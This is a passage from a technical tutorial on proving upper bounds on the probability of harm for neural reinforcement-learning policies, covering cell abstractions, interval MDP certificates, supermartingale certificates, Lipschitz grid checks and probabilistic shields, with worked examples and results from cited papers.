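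- The start state may be wrong. The limit of 0.06 holds for runs that begin in s. If the real system can restart in f after a crash, the worst-case probability from there is 0.2. Since z has an entry for every state, the test is to list all the states in which the system can start and compare the largest of their entries with λ.
- The deployed system may not match the model. Suppose "fast" really leads to a fault with probability 0.4 instead of 0.3. The worst case is then 0.08, although the certificate for 0.06 passes. The system's logs can reveal the difference. In 1,000 uses of "fast", the model predicts about 300 faults, with a standard deviation of about 15, so 400 faults would be strong evidence against it. A monitor can also raise an alarm when the system enters a state or takes an action that the model lacks. If the claim is about one particular policy, a hash of the network's weights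 shows whether that policy is the one in service. Errors in very small probabilities are harder to find, because a transition that should occur once in a million steps may not appear in the logs at all.

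## Replacing a neural policy by a finite model that cannot understate harm

A checker needs a file that lists every state and every transition probability. Nobody can write one for a neural network that reads continuous quantities such as positions and speeds. Two sensor readings in 32-bit format already have about 10¹⁹ possible combinations, and the network can choose different action probabilities for each. Abstraction solves this by merging states into a smaller model, with worst-case assumptions about the differences between the merged states. According to *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2026), most of the verification methods it covers use some abstraction of the loop between policy and environment.

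### Cells instead of states

Suppose that s in the running example covers many situations, which differ in a sensor reading x between −1 and 1. The policy's network has a single hidden neuron, h = max(x, 0), and the log-odds of "fast" are

d = 2.4·h − 1.2·x − 2.94.

Log-odds of d correspond to a probability of 1/(1 + e⁻ᵈ). The network therefore picks "fast" with probability 0.0502 at x = 0, 0.1493 at x = −1 and x = 1, and between those two values elsewhere. In f, it always overrides. Each action has the same effects as before for every x.

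Building a finite model of this system takes four steps:

1. Divide the states into finitely many sets, called cells. Here, one cell holds all the situations in s and another holds f.
2. Find limits on the network's action probabilities that hold everywhere in a cell. In the cell s, "fast" has a probability between 0.05 and 0.15.
3. Find limits on where each action can lead from the cell. Here, "cautious" leads to a fault with probability 0.05 and "fast" with probability 0.3, so the total chance of a fault lies between 0.0625 and 0.0875.
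4. Let an imaginary adversary choose any probabilities within these limits, afresh at every step, so as to make harm as likely as possible.

The adversary sets the probability of the fault to 0.0875, and "override" then causes harm with probability 0.2. The model therefore gives a harm probability of 0.0875 × 0.2 = 0.0175, and the true probability of harm from any x in the cell is at most that.

Using the middle of the range instead of the adversary can understate harm. With the probability of "fast" set to 0.1, the probability of harm is again 0.015. The vector z(s) = 0.016, z(f) = 0.2 then passes every check and appears to prove a limit of 0.016. But that limit is false wherever the network picks "fast" with probability above 0.12, which happens for readings below −0.79 or above 0.79, about a fifth of the cell.

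*Property-driven Causal Abstractions for Markov Decision Processes* (2026) gives a counterexample of the same kind for models that merge states by weighted averaging. Merging two states lowers the maximum probability of reaching the target from 0.6 to 0.5. In another model, averaging raises the maximum to 1. Averaging can therefore understate or overstate the maximum probability, while intervals that cover all the merged states give valid bounds.

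### Why the finite model cannot understate harm

The proof needs two conditions:

- A cell counts as unsafe if it contains any unsafe state.
- For every state in any other cell, the true probabilities of moving to each cell next are among those that the adversary may choose.

Gracia and Lahijanian (2025), in *Beyond Interval MDPs*, call an abstraction sound if it meets conditions of this kind. *DARSY* (2026) applies the second condition to intervals estimated from samples, where that condition holds only with a stated confidence.

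Write vₖ(x) for the true probability of harm within k steps from state x, and Vₖ(c) for the highest probability that the adversary can achieve within k steps from cell c. The theorem is that vₖ(x) ≤ Vₖ(c) for every state x in c. The proof goes by induction on k:

1. If c is an unsafe cell, Vₖ(c) = 1 and the inequality holds for every k. If c isn't unsafe, x isn't either, so v₀(x) = 0 and the inequality holds for k = 0.
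2. Suppose the inequality holds for k − 1 steps. From a state x in a cell that isn't unsafe, vₖ(x) is the average of vₖ₋₁ over the possible next states. Replacing each next state's value by that of its cell can only raise this average.
3. The new average uses the true probabilities of moving from x to each cell. The adversary may choose exactly these probabilities, so the average is at most Vₖ(c).

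If the finite set of cells covers every state the system can reach, the result extends to an unlimited horizon. Each Vₖ(c) is at most the adversary's maximum over all time, so the same bound holds for every vₖ(x) and for the limit of vₖ(x) as k grows.

Bacci and Parker (2020), in *Probabilistic Guarantees for Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning*, proved the theorem for a bounded number of steps and built a tool on it, called MOSAIC. Their networks don't randomise. Chance enters through faults in the machinery that carries out the actions. For example, a "sticky" action happens twice with probability 0.2. They divide each cell into parts in which the network always picks the same action, and each part becomes one choice in an ordinary MDP. The adversary's only power is to choose the part. (Their written proof uses an abstract policy that selects the part by looking at the exact state, which the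 abstract model doesn't contain. Comparing with the adversary's maximum, as above, avoids the difficulty.)

To find the parts, MOSAIC computes rough limits on the network's output over a box of states. If the limits show that the network always or never picks a given action there, the box is finished. Otherwise MOSAIC halves it and tries again. For the second condition, interval arithmetic gives a box that contains every state an action could lead to.

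Bacci and Parker tested the tool on two standard control tasks, balancing a pendulum and balancing a pole on a moving cart. Both networks had three layers of 64 neurons. The models covered seven time steps, while training episodes could last 1,000. The pendulum model had about 225,000 states after refinement, and the cart model had up to 75,000. The runs took roughly 50 and 30 minutes, respectively. The tool builds its cells outwards from the starting states, and the number of cells grows with each added step.

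### A certificate for interval probabilities

The cell model in the example is an interval MDP, since it gives only limits for the transition probabilities. Its certificate is again a value vector z, but the check on each row (a state and an action) must hold for every distribution the adversary could choose. If the next state is i with a probability pᵢ between lᵢ and uᵢ, the value of the current state must be at least the largest average p·z = Σ pᵢ·zᵢ over all choices of pᵢ that respect these limits and add up to 1.

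Finding that largest average is itself a small linear program. Its dual leads to a test with one extra number per row, μ. For any μ whatsoever,

p·z ≤ μ + Σᵢ [uᵢ·(zᵢ − μ)⁺ − lᵢ·(μ − zᵢ)⁺],

where (a)⁺ means a if a is positive and 0 otherwise. The proof takes three lines:

1. The probabilities add up to 1, so p·z = μ + Σ pᵢ·(zᵢ − μ).
2. If zᵢ is at least μ, the term pᵢ·(zᵢ − μ) is largest when pᵢ is at its upper limit, so it is at most uᵢ·(zᵢ − μ).
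3. If zᵢ is below μ, the term is negative and is largest when pᵢ is at its lower limit, so it is at most −lᵢ·(μ − zᵢ).

The checker computes the right-hand side for each row and accepts the row if the current state's value is at least that large. The check is sound even if μ is badly chosen, because a bad choice can only make the test harder to pass.

In the running example, the row for the cell s has these limits:

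| Next state | Lower limit | Upper limit | z |
|---|---|---|---|
| fault f | 0.0625 | 0.0875 | 0.2 |
| safe end | 0.9125 | 0.9375 | 0 |

With μ = 0, the right-hand side is 0.0875·0.2 + 0.9375·0 = 0.0175. The vector z(s) = 0.0175, z(f) = 0.2 therefore passes, which proves a limit of 0.0175 for every reading in the cell. The vector with z(s) = 0.016, which passed against the mid-point model, now fails.

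For nonnegative values, setting μ = 0 uses every upper limit at once. That gives the exact worst case here because the safe end contributes nothing. In other rows it can overstate the worst case, because the upper limits may add up to more than 1. Suppose a cell leads to two others, with values 0.2 and 0.1, and each has a probability between 0.3 and 0.7. With μ = 0, the test requires 0.7·0.2 + 0.7·0.1 = 0.21, which is more than either value. With μ = 0.1, it requires 0.1 + 0.7·0.1 = 0.17, which is the true worst case, where the adversary assigns probability 0.7 to the worse cell and 0.3 to the other.

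A solver can always find a μ that makes the test exact. It first assigns every next state its lower limit, then distributes the remaining probability in order of decreasing value, raising each state to its upper limit until the probability runs out. The value of the state where it runs out is the μ needed. States with higher values are at their upper limits and states with lower values are at their lower limits, so both inequalities in the proof become equalities.

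One could instead test the extreme distributions one by one, as the partial-knowledge certificate did for "fast". *On the Complexity of Robust Markov Decision Processes and Bisimulation Metrics* (2026) shows that the permitted distributions of a row form a convex polytope, a region with flat sides, and a linear function on a polytope is always largest at a corner. But the number of corners can grow exponentially, as Bahmani, Paul and colleagues (2026) point out in *Automata-Theoretic Verification of Interval Markov Decision Processes*. A row with 21 next states, each with a probability between 1/42 and 3/42, has 3,879,876 corners, while the test with μ takes 21 terms.

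A linear program can also find z and all the μ together, because nonnegative unknowns whose difference is zᵢ − μ can replace (zᵢ − μ)⁺ and (μ − zᵢ)⁺. This works because the adversary and any choices left in the model are both set to maximize harm. The survey *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2024) reports that duality gives tractable linear programs in this case, but that the program is nonconvex when the policy and the adversary have opposing objectives. That harder problem arises when designing a safe policy, but not when certifying an existing one.

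### Networks that randomise

Bacci and Parker (2022), in *Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, extended their method to networks that choose actions at random, like the one in the running example. The action probabilities of such a network vary continuously, so splitting a cell into parts where they are constant would never end. The method splits cells only until the probabilities within each are similar, then uses an interval MDP, in which the adversary chooses the exact probabilities from the range that remains.

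The limits on the network's output come from mixed-integer linear programming, which is linear programming with some unknowns restricted to whole numbers. Each hidden neuron outputs h = max(a, 0), where a is a weighted sum of its inputs. A switch t, which must be 0 or 1, turns this into linear inequalities:

- 0 ≤ h − a ≤ M·t
- 0 ≤ h ≤ M·(1 − t)

M is a number larger than any value that can occur. If t = 0, the first line forces h = a, and if t = 1, the second forces h = 0. The inequalities for all neurons and the cell together define exactly what the network can output in that cell. A solver then finds the highest and lowest score the network can give each action there.

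A softmax function turns scores into probabilities by dividing the exponential of each score by the sum of all the exponentials. An action's probability is highest when its own score is highest and the others are lowest, so limits on the scores give limits on the probabilities. The probability limits are valid but often loose, because the scores may reach their extremes at different points of the cell. If all the scores change by the same amount, the probabilities stay the same, yet their limits can be far apart.

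When the limits for some action differ by more than a threshold φ, the method splits the cell. It first evaluates the network at 1,000 random points, and if the outputs already differ by more than φ, it splits the cell without running the slow solver. It chooses the cut that best separates points where an action is likely from points where it is unlikely. In the running example, a cut at the midpoint, x = 0, does not help, because the probability of "fast" still ranges from 0.05 to 0.15 in both halves. Cuts at −0.5 and 0.5 leave a middle cell where the probability of "fast" is at most 0.088, which lowers the limit on harm there to 0.0144, while the limit in the two outer cells stays at 0.0175.

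Bacci and Parker trained networks with two hidden layers of 32 or 64 neurons for three tasks. In the first, a paddle must keep a ball bouncing. In the second, a car must avoid hitting the car ahead by speeding up or slowing down at 1 m/s². The third is again the pendulum. The cells were rectangles, octagons or polyhedra whose sides had other fixed directions. The tool could optionally reuse an earlier cell whenever a new one lay entirely inside it. This saves time but raises the bound, because the earlier cell also contains states that the new one doesn't.

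| Task | Steps | Cells | φ | Reuse | Bound on harm | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball, small start region | 20 | rectangles | 0.1 | yes | 0 | 1 |
| Ball, large start region | 20 | rectangles | 0.1 | yes | 0.63 | 30 |
| Ball, large start region | 20 | rectangles | 0.1 | no | 0.006 | 91 |
| Ball, large start region | 20 | octagons | 0.1 | yes | 0 | 33 |
| Car | 7 | rectangles | 0.5 | yes | 0.62 | 29 |
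| Car | 7 | rectangles | 0.33 | yes | 0.084 | 85 |
| Car | 7 | other polyhedra | 0.33 | yes | 0.47 | 70 |
| Car | 7 | octagons | 0.33 | no | 0.031 | 152 |
| Pendulum | 6 | rectangles | 0.5 | yes | 0.057 | 71 |

All these bounds are valid, but some are high mostly because the cells are crude. The analysis with octagons proved that the ball policy never fails within 20 steps, so the bound of 0.63 from rectangles was entirely due to the cruder cells. The bounds for the car differ by a factor of 20. It therefore helps to know how a bound changed when the tool used finer cells. If it dropped sharply, it was probably still far from the true probability.

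The thresholds explain part of the looseness. With φ = 0.5, the adversary can shift up to half of the probability from one action to another at every step. Lower thresholds need more cells and more time. For the pendulum, all runs with lower thresholds or other cell shapes exceeded the three-hour limit. Most of the time went into building the model rather than solving the interval MDP.

The horizons are also short. The car can start 3 m behind the one ahead while driving 4 m/s faster. Braking at 1 m/s², it needs 8 m to lose that speed difference, so it will eventually collide whatever the policy does. A bound of 0.031 is possible only because the seven steps end before the collision. The bound is correct for those steps, but we can infer little from it about a whole drive.

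If a policy has memory, its hidden state must also be part of the cell. In *Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Marzari and Marchesini (2026) say that existing over-approximations of hidden states are often too coarse to give a conclusive answer. They instead sample the hidden states that a trained policy produces and estimate how often it misbehaves. Their error bounds hold with high confidence rather than certainty, so the results can't replace the sound limits that the theorem requires.

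### Tighter models

Loose bounds can also be tightened without making the cells smaller. Intervals bound the probability of reaching each next cell separately, so they allow combinations of probabilities that the real system can't produce. Gracia and Lahijanian illustrate this with a system whose random disturbance falls into one of five bands, each with probability 1/5. From a certain cell, the first band leads to region 1 or 2, the second to region 2 or 3, and so on up to region 5 or 6, depending on the exact state within the cell.

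Regions 1 and 6 can each receive probability at most 1/5, and the other four at most 2/5 each. An interval MDP keeps only these limits, so its adversary may put 1/5 on region 1 and 2/5 each on regions 2 and 3. If harm is certain from those three regions and impossible from the others, the bound on the probability of harm is 1. But the fourth and fifth bands never lead to regions 1, 2 or 3, so the true probability is at most 3/5.

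Gracia and Lahijanian therefore keep the bands in the model. Each band has a fixed probability, and the adversary chooses only among the regions to which that band can lead. They call the result a set-valued MDP and prove that, for the same cells and bands, its bounds are never looser than those of the interval model. The certificate becomes simpler as well. Each row requires

z(q) ≥ Σ (probability of the band) · (largest z among the regions it can reach),

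so the checker needs no μ.

The experiments compare the average gap between the upper and lower bounds on the probability of success, taken over the cells. The times include building and solving the model.

| System | Cells | Gap, interval MDP | Gap, set-valued MDP | Minutes, interval | Minutes, set-valued |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle, 2 dimensions | 5,626 | 0.048 | 0.020 | 19.3 | 5.1 |
| Vehicle, 3 dimensions | 27,001 | 0.497 | 0.260 | 13.3 | 27.9 |
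| Heating in 4 rooms | 20,737 | 0.150 | 0.021 | 1.9 | 7.4 |

The heating system is closest to the problem of certifying a given policy, because its controller was fixed in advance. Averaged over a random sample of starting cells, the guaranteed probability of success rose from 0.857 to 0.975, so the bound on the probability of failure fell from 0.143 to 0.025. Nearly every simulated run succeeded. A third kind of model, which adds bounds for groups of regions to an interval MDP, gave a gap of 0.102 and took two and a half hours. It exceeded the six-hour time limit on the larger versions of the three-dimensional vehicle.

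None of these controllers is a neural network, and the calculations assume that the system's dynamics are known exactly, but the idea carries over to a network that randomises. In the running example, "cautious" has a probability of at least 0.85 and "fast" of at least 0.05, whatever the reading. These form two fixed bands, and the adversary chooses the action for the remaining band of 0.1. The bound is 0.85·0.01 + 0.05·0.06 + 0.1·0.06 = 0.0175. The bands don't improve the bound in this small case because the intervals were already exact, but they could with many actions and overlapping destinations.

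Even with better models, the number of cells grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. The heating benchmark divides each room's temperature range into 12 intervals, so two rooms need 144 cells, three need 1,728 and four need 20,736, plus one unsafe cell in each case. Ten rooms would need about 60 billion. A network that reads camera images has thousands of inputs, too many for any grid of cells to cover.

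### Evidence for the network's limits

The certificate for 0.0175 depends on the claim that the network never picks "fast" with probability above 0.15 in the cell. If a faulty tool reported 0.12 instead, the false limit of 0.016 would pass every test on z. Such faults are easy to make. The formula that Bacci and Parker print for the upper limit of a softmax uses 1 minus the lowest score of each other action, where it should use the lowest score itself. This looks like a misprint, and their program may well be correct. But a program that followed the printed formula would report an upper limit of about 0.061 for "fast" in the running example, which would give a false limit on harm of 0.013.

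The network's limits therefore need their own certificates, which linear programming duality also supplies. *Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification* (Gokavarapu, 2025) defines a dual bound certificate. Let v be the list of all values in the network, and suppose it satisfies the inequalities Av ≤ b. A certificate that a weighted sum g·v is at most β consists of nonnegative multipliers λ with λA = g and λb ≤ β. These multipliers prove the bound because g·v = λAv ≤ λb ≤ β. A checker can confirm the two conditions using exact fractions.

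For the small network, x lies between −1 and 1. Three linear inequalities enclose the graph of h = max(x, 0) over that range, but they can't describe it exactly because it bends: h ≥ 0, h ≥ x and h ≤ 0.5·x + 0.5. The boundary of the last one is the straight line between the two ends of the graph. Multiplying that inequality by 2.4 gives 2.4·h − 1.2·x ≤ 1.2, so the log-odds d are at most −1.74. Multiplying each of the other two by 1.2 and adding them gives 2.4·h − 1.2·x ≥ 0, so d is at least −2.94. The whole certificate consists of the multipliers 2.4, 1.2 and 1.2.

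Plain interval arithmetic gives a looser limit because it does not account for how h depends on x. It allows 2.4·h to reach 2.4 while −1.2·x reaches 1.2, so d and the probability of "fast" could each be as high as 0.66. The limit on harm would then be about 0.043 instead of 0.0175.

Converting log-odds to probabilities requires an exponential, which fractions can't represent exactly. The probability of "fast" is at most 0.15 if e^1.74 is at least 17/3, or about 5.667. The first seven terms of the exponential series, 1 + 1.74 + 1.74²/2 + …, add up to more than 5.685, and all later terms are positive, so a checker can verify this step with fractions too.

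In deeper networks, the enclosing lines for each neuron depend on limits for its input, and those limits need proofs too. Linear inequalities alone can't always prove them. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) gives the example of a neuron with input b and output f = max(b, 0). If f is at most 5, then b is at most 5, even if the best limit previously known for b was 7. This conclusion depends on the shape of the function, so the checker needs a separate rule for such steps.

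The enclosing lines may also be too loose to prove the desired limit. A solver then splits the problem into cases, such as whether a particular neuron's input is positive or negative, and the proof becomes a tree with a leaf for each final case. At each leaf, a vector of multipliers combines the inequalities into a contradiction, as in Farkas' lemma. The checker verifies these contradictions and confirms that the branches cover every case. *Proof-Carrying Verification for ReLU Networks via Rational Certificates* (2025) shows that a contradiction in d variables needs at most d + 1 nonzero multipliers, so each leaf can be compact. The number of leaves can still grow exponentially with the number of neurons whose input could have either sign.

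Part of this already exists as software. According to *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025), the network verifier Marabou can produce proofs for several piecewise-linear activation functions, and its built-in checker tests them. *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (2025) reports the first certified proof checker for neural network verification. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) describes work in progress on a method that replaces the network with a simpler one. Its proofs have two parts, one showing that the simpler network is safe and one showing that it covers everything the original can do. A certificate for a cell model needs the same two parts, but with probabilities.

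For a neural policy, the complete file of evidence would have to contain four things:

| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The cells cover all starting states, and every cell with an unsafe state counts as unsafe | The inequalities that describe each cell |
| The network's action probabilities stay within the limits | Multipliers or proof trees for the scores, and limits on the exponentials |
| Each action leads only to the cells listed for it | Multipliers for linear dynamics, or interval arithmetic with safe rounding for others |
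| Harm has probability at most λ in the interval MDP | The value vector z and one μ per row |

No published tool seems to export all four together, though one may exist. Bacci and Parker's program returns a bound but relies on the Gurobi solver, which the recipient has to trust. *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* predicts that the lack of certificates will become an obstacle for the newer network verifiers that give probabilistic guarantees, because proofs about these verifiers' results will require formal libraries for probability theory or differential equations. The cell method needs less library support, because once the exponentials are bounded, its probabilities can be checked using inequalities between fractions.

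The amount of evidence may be the bigger obstacle. The bound of 0.031 for the car required 7,609 cells. Each cell has two actions with two limits each, which makes about 30,000 statements about the network, and each statement needs its own multipliers or proof tree.

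## Bounding harm without a finite model of the policy

The cell method divides the state space so that the value vector has finitely many entries. A formula can instead give a value to each of infinitely many states, and a proof based on it can cover an unlimited number of steps. A small program can also remove the need to analyse the network by blocking any choice that would break the certificate's inequalities.

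### A function instead of a list

Suppose the policy is fixed and V is a function that gives every state a number. V certifies a limit on harm if it meets three conditions:

- V is never negative.
- V is at least 1 in every unsafe state.
- From any state where V is below 1, the expected value of V after one step is at most its present value.

The probability of harm is then at most V(start). With finitely many states, a value vector for the policy satisfies the same conditions.

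A random sequence whose expected next value never exceeds its present value is a supermartingale, so V is called a supermartingale certificate. *A Learner-Verifier Framework for Neural Network Controllers and Certificates of Stochastic Systems* (Chatterjee, Henzinger and colleagues, 2023) calls this kind a stochastic barrier function and scales it to be at most 1 at the start and at least 1/λ in unsafe states. Multiplying that function by λ gives the version used here.

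The bound follows from Ville's inequality, under which a nonnegative supermartingale starting at v has probability at most v/c of ever reaching a level c. Here c is 1, because V reaches 1 in every run that causes harm. The proof is nearly the same as for value vectors. If each run stops as soon as V reaches 1, the expected value of V after any number of steps is still at most V(start). The stopped runs contribute at least their total probability to this expected value, and the other runs contribute at least 0, so V reaches 1 with probability at most V(start).

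For example, suppose a random walk starts at 3, and each step goes up by 1 with probability 0.3 or down by 1 with probability 0.7. The walk stops safely at 0, and 10 is unsafe. The function V(x) = (7/3)^(x−10) equals 1 at 10, and one step multiplies it on average by 0.3·(7/3) + 0.7·(3/7) = 1. It therefore meets all three conditions, and the probability of harm from 3 is at most (3/7)⁷, or about 0.0027. The exact probability is about 0.0024. The bound is slightly high because V(0) is about 0.0002 when it could be 0. If the walk could continue below 0 forever, it would have infinitely many states, and no value vector could list them all. The same formula would still apply, and the bound would be exact.

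### A linear program with infinitely many unknowns

Finding the lowest V is still a linear program, but it now has infinitely many unknowns and inequalities, so no solver can handle it directly.

*The Linear Programming Approach to Reach-Avoid Problems for Markov Decision Processes* makes the problem finite in two steps. It first restricts V to weighted sums of chosen functions, such as bell-shaped bumps, so that only the weights are unknown. This can loosen the bound but cannot make it false. It then imposes the inequalities only at randomly sampled states and actions. V may violate an inequality between the samples, so the guarantee becomes probabilistic.

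*A Semidefinite Programming Approach to Control Synthesis for Stochastic Reach-Avoid Problems* (Držajić, Kariotoglou and colleagues, 2017) avoids sampling by using polynomials. If the system's dynamics are also polynomial, each family of inequalities requires a polynomial to be nonnegative over a region. One way to prove this is to write the polynomial as a sum of squares. For example, x² − 4x + 5 is never negative because it equals (x − 2)² + 1. Semidefinite programming, an extension of linear programming, can search for such squares. The recipient only has to multiply out the squares and compare coefficients, although someone must first turn the solver's rounded numbers into exact fractions.

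Držajić and colleagues tested the method on a two-dimensional system over seven steps, bounding the highest achievable probability of success. The method took less than 11 seconds, compared with 638 seconds for a fine grid. But even the most accurate of three variants gave bounds that were too high by 0.186 on average. If the unsafe region replaced the target, an error of that size would make it impossible to prove a limit like 0.02. With ten state and ten control variables, the same variant needed about two and a half minutes of optimisation, and the fastest variant about eight seconds.

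### Training a second network

Most neural policies aren't polynomials, so V needs a more flexible form. Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Control Policies for Stochastic Systems with Reach-avoid Guarantees*, represent V by a second neural network, which they train in a loop:

1. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm, PPO, trains a first version of the policy.
2. A program called the learner trains V on sample states, with a penalty wherever V breaks one of the conditions. It can adjust the policy at the same time.
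3. A program called the verifier checks the conditions over the whole state space.
4. If the check fails, the states where it failed join the learner's samples, the verifier's grid becomes finer, and the loop repeats until V passes or time runs out.

Their certificate also proves that the system reaches a target. This requires V to fall by at least a fixed amount ε per step, on average, until the system gets there, but ε can be 0 if the certificate only has to bound harm.

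*Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (2026) stresses that training alone proves nothing. The proof comes entirely from the verifier, because the learner estimates expected values from random samples and uses only finitely many states, so V may fail at any other state.

### Checking the states between grid points

The verifier can't test every point of a continuum, so it tests the points of a grid and uses a Lipschitz constant L of V to bound how much V can change away from them. Moving the state by a distance τ changes V by at most L·τ.

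Suppose the walk in the example can take any real value, stopping safely at or below 0 and causing harm at or above 10. The function (7/3)^(x−10) leaves no margin, because its expected value stays constant at each step. Using V(x) = 2^(x−10), capped at 1, provides a margin because V falls by at least 5% per step on average (0.3·2 + 0.7/2 = 0.95). However, it gives a looser bound on the probability of harm when the walk starts at 3, which is 1/128, or about 0.0078.

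The capped V has a Lipschitz constant of about 0.69, so moving the state by τ changes V and its expected next value by at most 0.69·τ each. If V falls by at least 1.39·τ on average at a grid point, the inequality holds for every state within τ of that point. Near 0, V is only about 0.001 and falls by about 0.00005, so τ can be at most 0.000035. A uniform grid for this one-dimensional system needs about 142,000 points.

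With a policy network in the loop, moving the state also changes the action. Žikelić and colleagues therefore require a margin of τ·K at each grid point, where

K = L_V·(L_f·(L_π + 1) + 1)

and L_V, L_f and L_π are Lipschitz constants of V, the dynamics and the policy. There is no general formula for the expected value of a neural network over random noise, so the verifier bounds it from above. It splits the noise into ranges, uses interval arithmetic to find the highest V that each range could lead to, and weights the results by the probabilities of the ranges.

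A low limit on the probability of harm requires a much finer grid. In *Policy Verification in Stochastic Dynamical Systems Using Logarithmic Neural Certificates*, Badings, Koops and colleagues (2024) point out that if V is at most 1 at the start and the limit is 10⁻⁶, V has to reach at least a million in unsafe states. Its Lipschitz constant is then at least 999,999 divided by the distance between the starting and unsafe regions. They instead train the network to represent the logarithm of V, which only has to rise from 0 to about 13.8. They also compute tighter Lipschitz constants and refine the grid only where this could help.

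With the logarithm, a uniform grid of only 136 points is enough for the walk. The logarithm of the expected next value is at least 0.051 below the logarithm of V in every state, however small V is, and the Lipschitz constant is still about 0.69.

### What the experiments certified

Žikelić and colleagues tested their method on three tasks, with a three-hour limit and two hidden layers of 128 units in each network. The guarantees hold for an unlimited number of steps:

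| Task | Proven probability of success | Implied limit on harm |
|---|---|---|
| Two-dimensional linear system | 93.3% | 0.067 |
| Pendulum with noise | 92.1% | 0.079 |
| Avoiding two obstacles | 90.4% | 0.096 |

By contrast, Bacci and Parker's cell models covered only 6 to 20 steps. A grid used only to check an inequality doesn't accumulate errors from step to step the way a cell model can, but the number of grid points still grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

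The method can fail to certify the policy a developer brings. In a second experiment, Žikelić and colleagues trained the policies only briefly. When they kept those policies fixed and trained only V, the method failed on all three tasks. When the learner could also change the policy, the method certified 96.7% for the linear system and 80.9% for obstacle avoidance, but still failed on the pendulum. As with a failed search for a value vector, a failure with a fixed policy doesn't show that the policy is unsafe. If the learner changes the policy, the certificate applies only to the changed policy, so someone has to test its performance again.

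Badings and colleagues used logarithmic certificates to consistently prove success probabilities as high as 99.9999%. This implies a limit of 10⁻⁶ on the probability of harm, a hundred times lower than the limit in Dalrymple's sample specification. Badings and colleagues' loop also updates the policy as it runs.

Reinforcement learning often trains a value function to estimate future reward. *Value Functions as Supermartingale Certificates* (Abate, Contro and colleagues, 2026) proves that, under suitable rewards, this function can also serve as the certificate. In one of the paper's designs, the certificate is the highest possible total reward minus the value function. The theorems cover only requirements that the policy meets with probability 1, so they can't yet prove a limit such as 0.02 on the probability of harm. The experiments used a small grid world in which the value function could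 be calculated by solving equations.

### Models with unknown constants

A model may contain a constant whose exact value is unknown, such as a failure rate. *Supermartingale Certificates for Parametric MDPs* (Mallik and Žikelić, 2026) adds the constant to the state and keeps it fixed. Any method for ordinary MDPs then applies, and V becomes a function of both the state and the constant. In the walk, if each step goes up with an unknown probability q below 0.5, then V(x, q) = ((1 − q)/q)^(x−10) is a certificate for every such q. Starting from 3, the bound is 0.0027 for q = 0.3 and 0.00006 for q = 0.2. An interval MDP would instead let the adversary choose a new q at every step.

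Their tool assumes that V is a polynomial with unknown coefficients and uses a constraint solver to find them. They tested it on a random walk with up to two unknown constants. The tool had to divide the possible constants into those for which some policy reaches a distant region with probability at least 0.9, and those for which every policy stays out of it with probability at least 0.1. With the solver MathSAT5, it classified 85% of the range in 91 to 144 seconds in each of three variants, but one variant exceeded the 15-minute limit when the target was 87.5%. If the distant region were unsafe, the second kind of result would show only that the probability of harm is at most 0.9, which is far too weak for safety.

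One certificate printed in the paper is wrong, and a reader can find the error by hand. It is meant to prove that, under every policy, the walk stays at or below 90 with probability at least 0.1. V is 0.011·s plus a constant, where s is the position. At each step, the policy adds between 0 and 0.6, an unknown drift adds between −0.25 and −0.125, and noise subtracts 0.25 on average. If the policy adds 0.6, the walk rises by 0.1 to 0.225 per step on average, so V rises too and the third condition fails. The bound is also false, because a policy that always adds 0.6 takes the walk past 90 with probability above 0.99. The error may be a misprint in the range of the drift, and the tool may be correct.

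### What an outsider has to recompute

An outsider can check a polynomial V with algebra, but checking a neural V means running the verifier's whole calculation again. The developer has to supply the weights of both networks, the dynamics with a Lipschitz constant, the distribution of the noise, the starting and unsafe regions, and the grid. The outsider then has to:

- confirm that the grid covers the state space
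- bound V over every cell that touches the starting or unsafe region
- recompute the Lipschitz constants of both networks from their weights
- bound the expected next value of V at every grid point where V could be below 1 nearby, and compare it with V minus the margin

Simple Lipschitz constants are easy to recompute. Each layer contributes the largest sum of absolute weights leaving any one of its units, and the constant is the product of these sums. Finding the smallest valid constant is intractable, but a larger one is still sound.

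Most of the computation goes into the expected values. With a thousand grid points in each of two dimensions and a hundred ranges of noise, the outsider has to evaluate V 100 million times. For a network of the size used by Žikelić and colleagues, that takes about 1.7 trillion multiplications, and interval arithmetic roughly doubles the number. Double precision with safe rounding is enough, but exact fractions would be very slow.

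The outsider can ignore the training, but the checker must now include a sound method for bounding neural networks, and that method becomes part of the trusted base.

### Enforcing the inequalities while the policy runs

A shield is a program that restricts a policy's choices while it runs. In the running example, suppose the limits on harm are 0.02 in s and 0.2 in f. If the policy picks "fast" in s with probability p, the expected limit after the step is

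(1 − p)·0.05·0.2 + p·0.3·0.2 = 0.01 + 0.05·p.

This is at most 0.02 when p is at most 0.2. A shield that reduces any higher probability of "fast" to 0.2 therefore keeps the inequality for s true. In f, "retry" needs a limit of only 0.11 and "override" needs exactly 0.2, so the shield allows both.

Harm from s then has probability at most 0.02, whatever the network does. The partial-knowledge claim gives the same bound, but here the shield enforces the premise about "fast", so nobody has to analyse the network. The shield must sample the action itself, because a network that outputs a probability of 0.2 for "fast" could still pick it every time.

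The limits must leave at least one permitted action in every state. A limit of 0.1 in f would rule out every action there, because even "retry" leads directly to harm with probability 0.1 and may also lead back to s, where there is further risk. A recipient can check this as before, except that only one action per state has to satisfy the inequality.

Fixed limits can be needlessly strict. If the policy always retries after a fault, the limit in f can drop from 0.2 to 0.11, because 0.1 + 0.5·0.02 = 0.11. A fault is then less dangerous, so the policy may pick "fast" in s with probability up to about 0.53 under the same overall limit of 0.02.

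Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall (2025), in *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, let the policy make such trades while it learns. They add a number to each state, the safety level, which is the probability of harm still allowed from there. At every step, the policy chooses a mixture of actions and a safety level for each possible next state, subject to two rules:

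- The average of the next safety levels, weighted by the transition probabilities, can't exceed the present one.
- No safety level can be below β, an upper bound on the lowest probability of harm achievable from that state.

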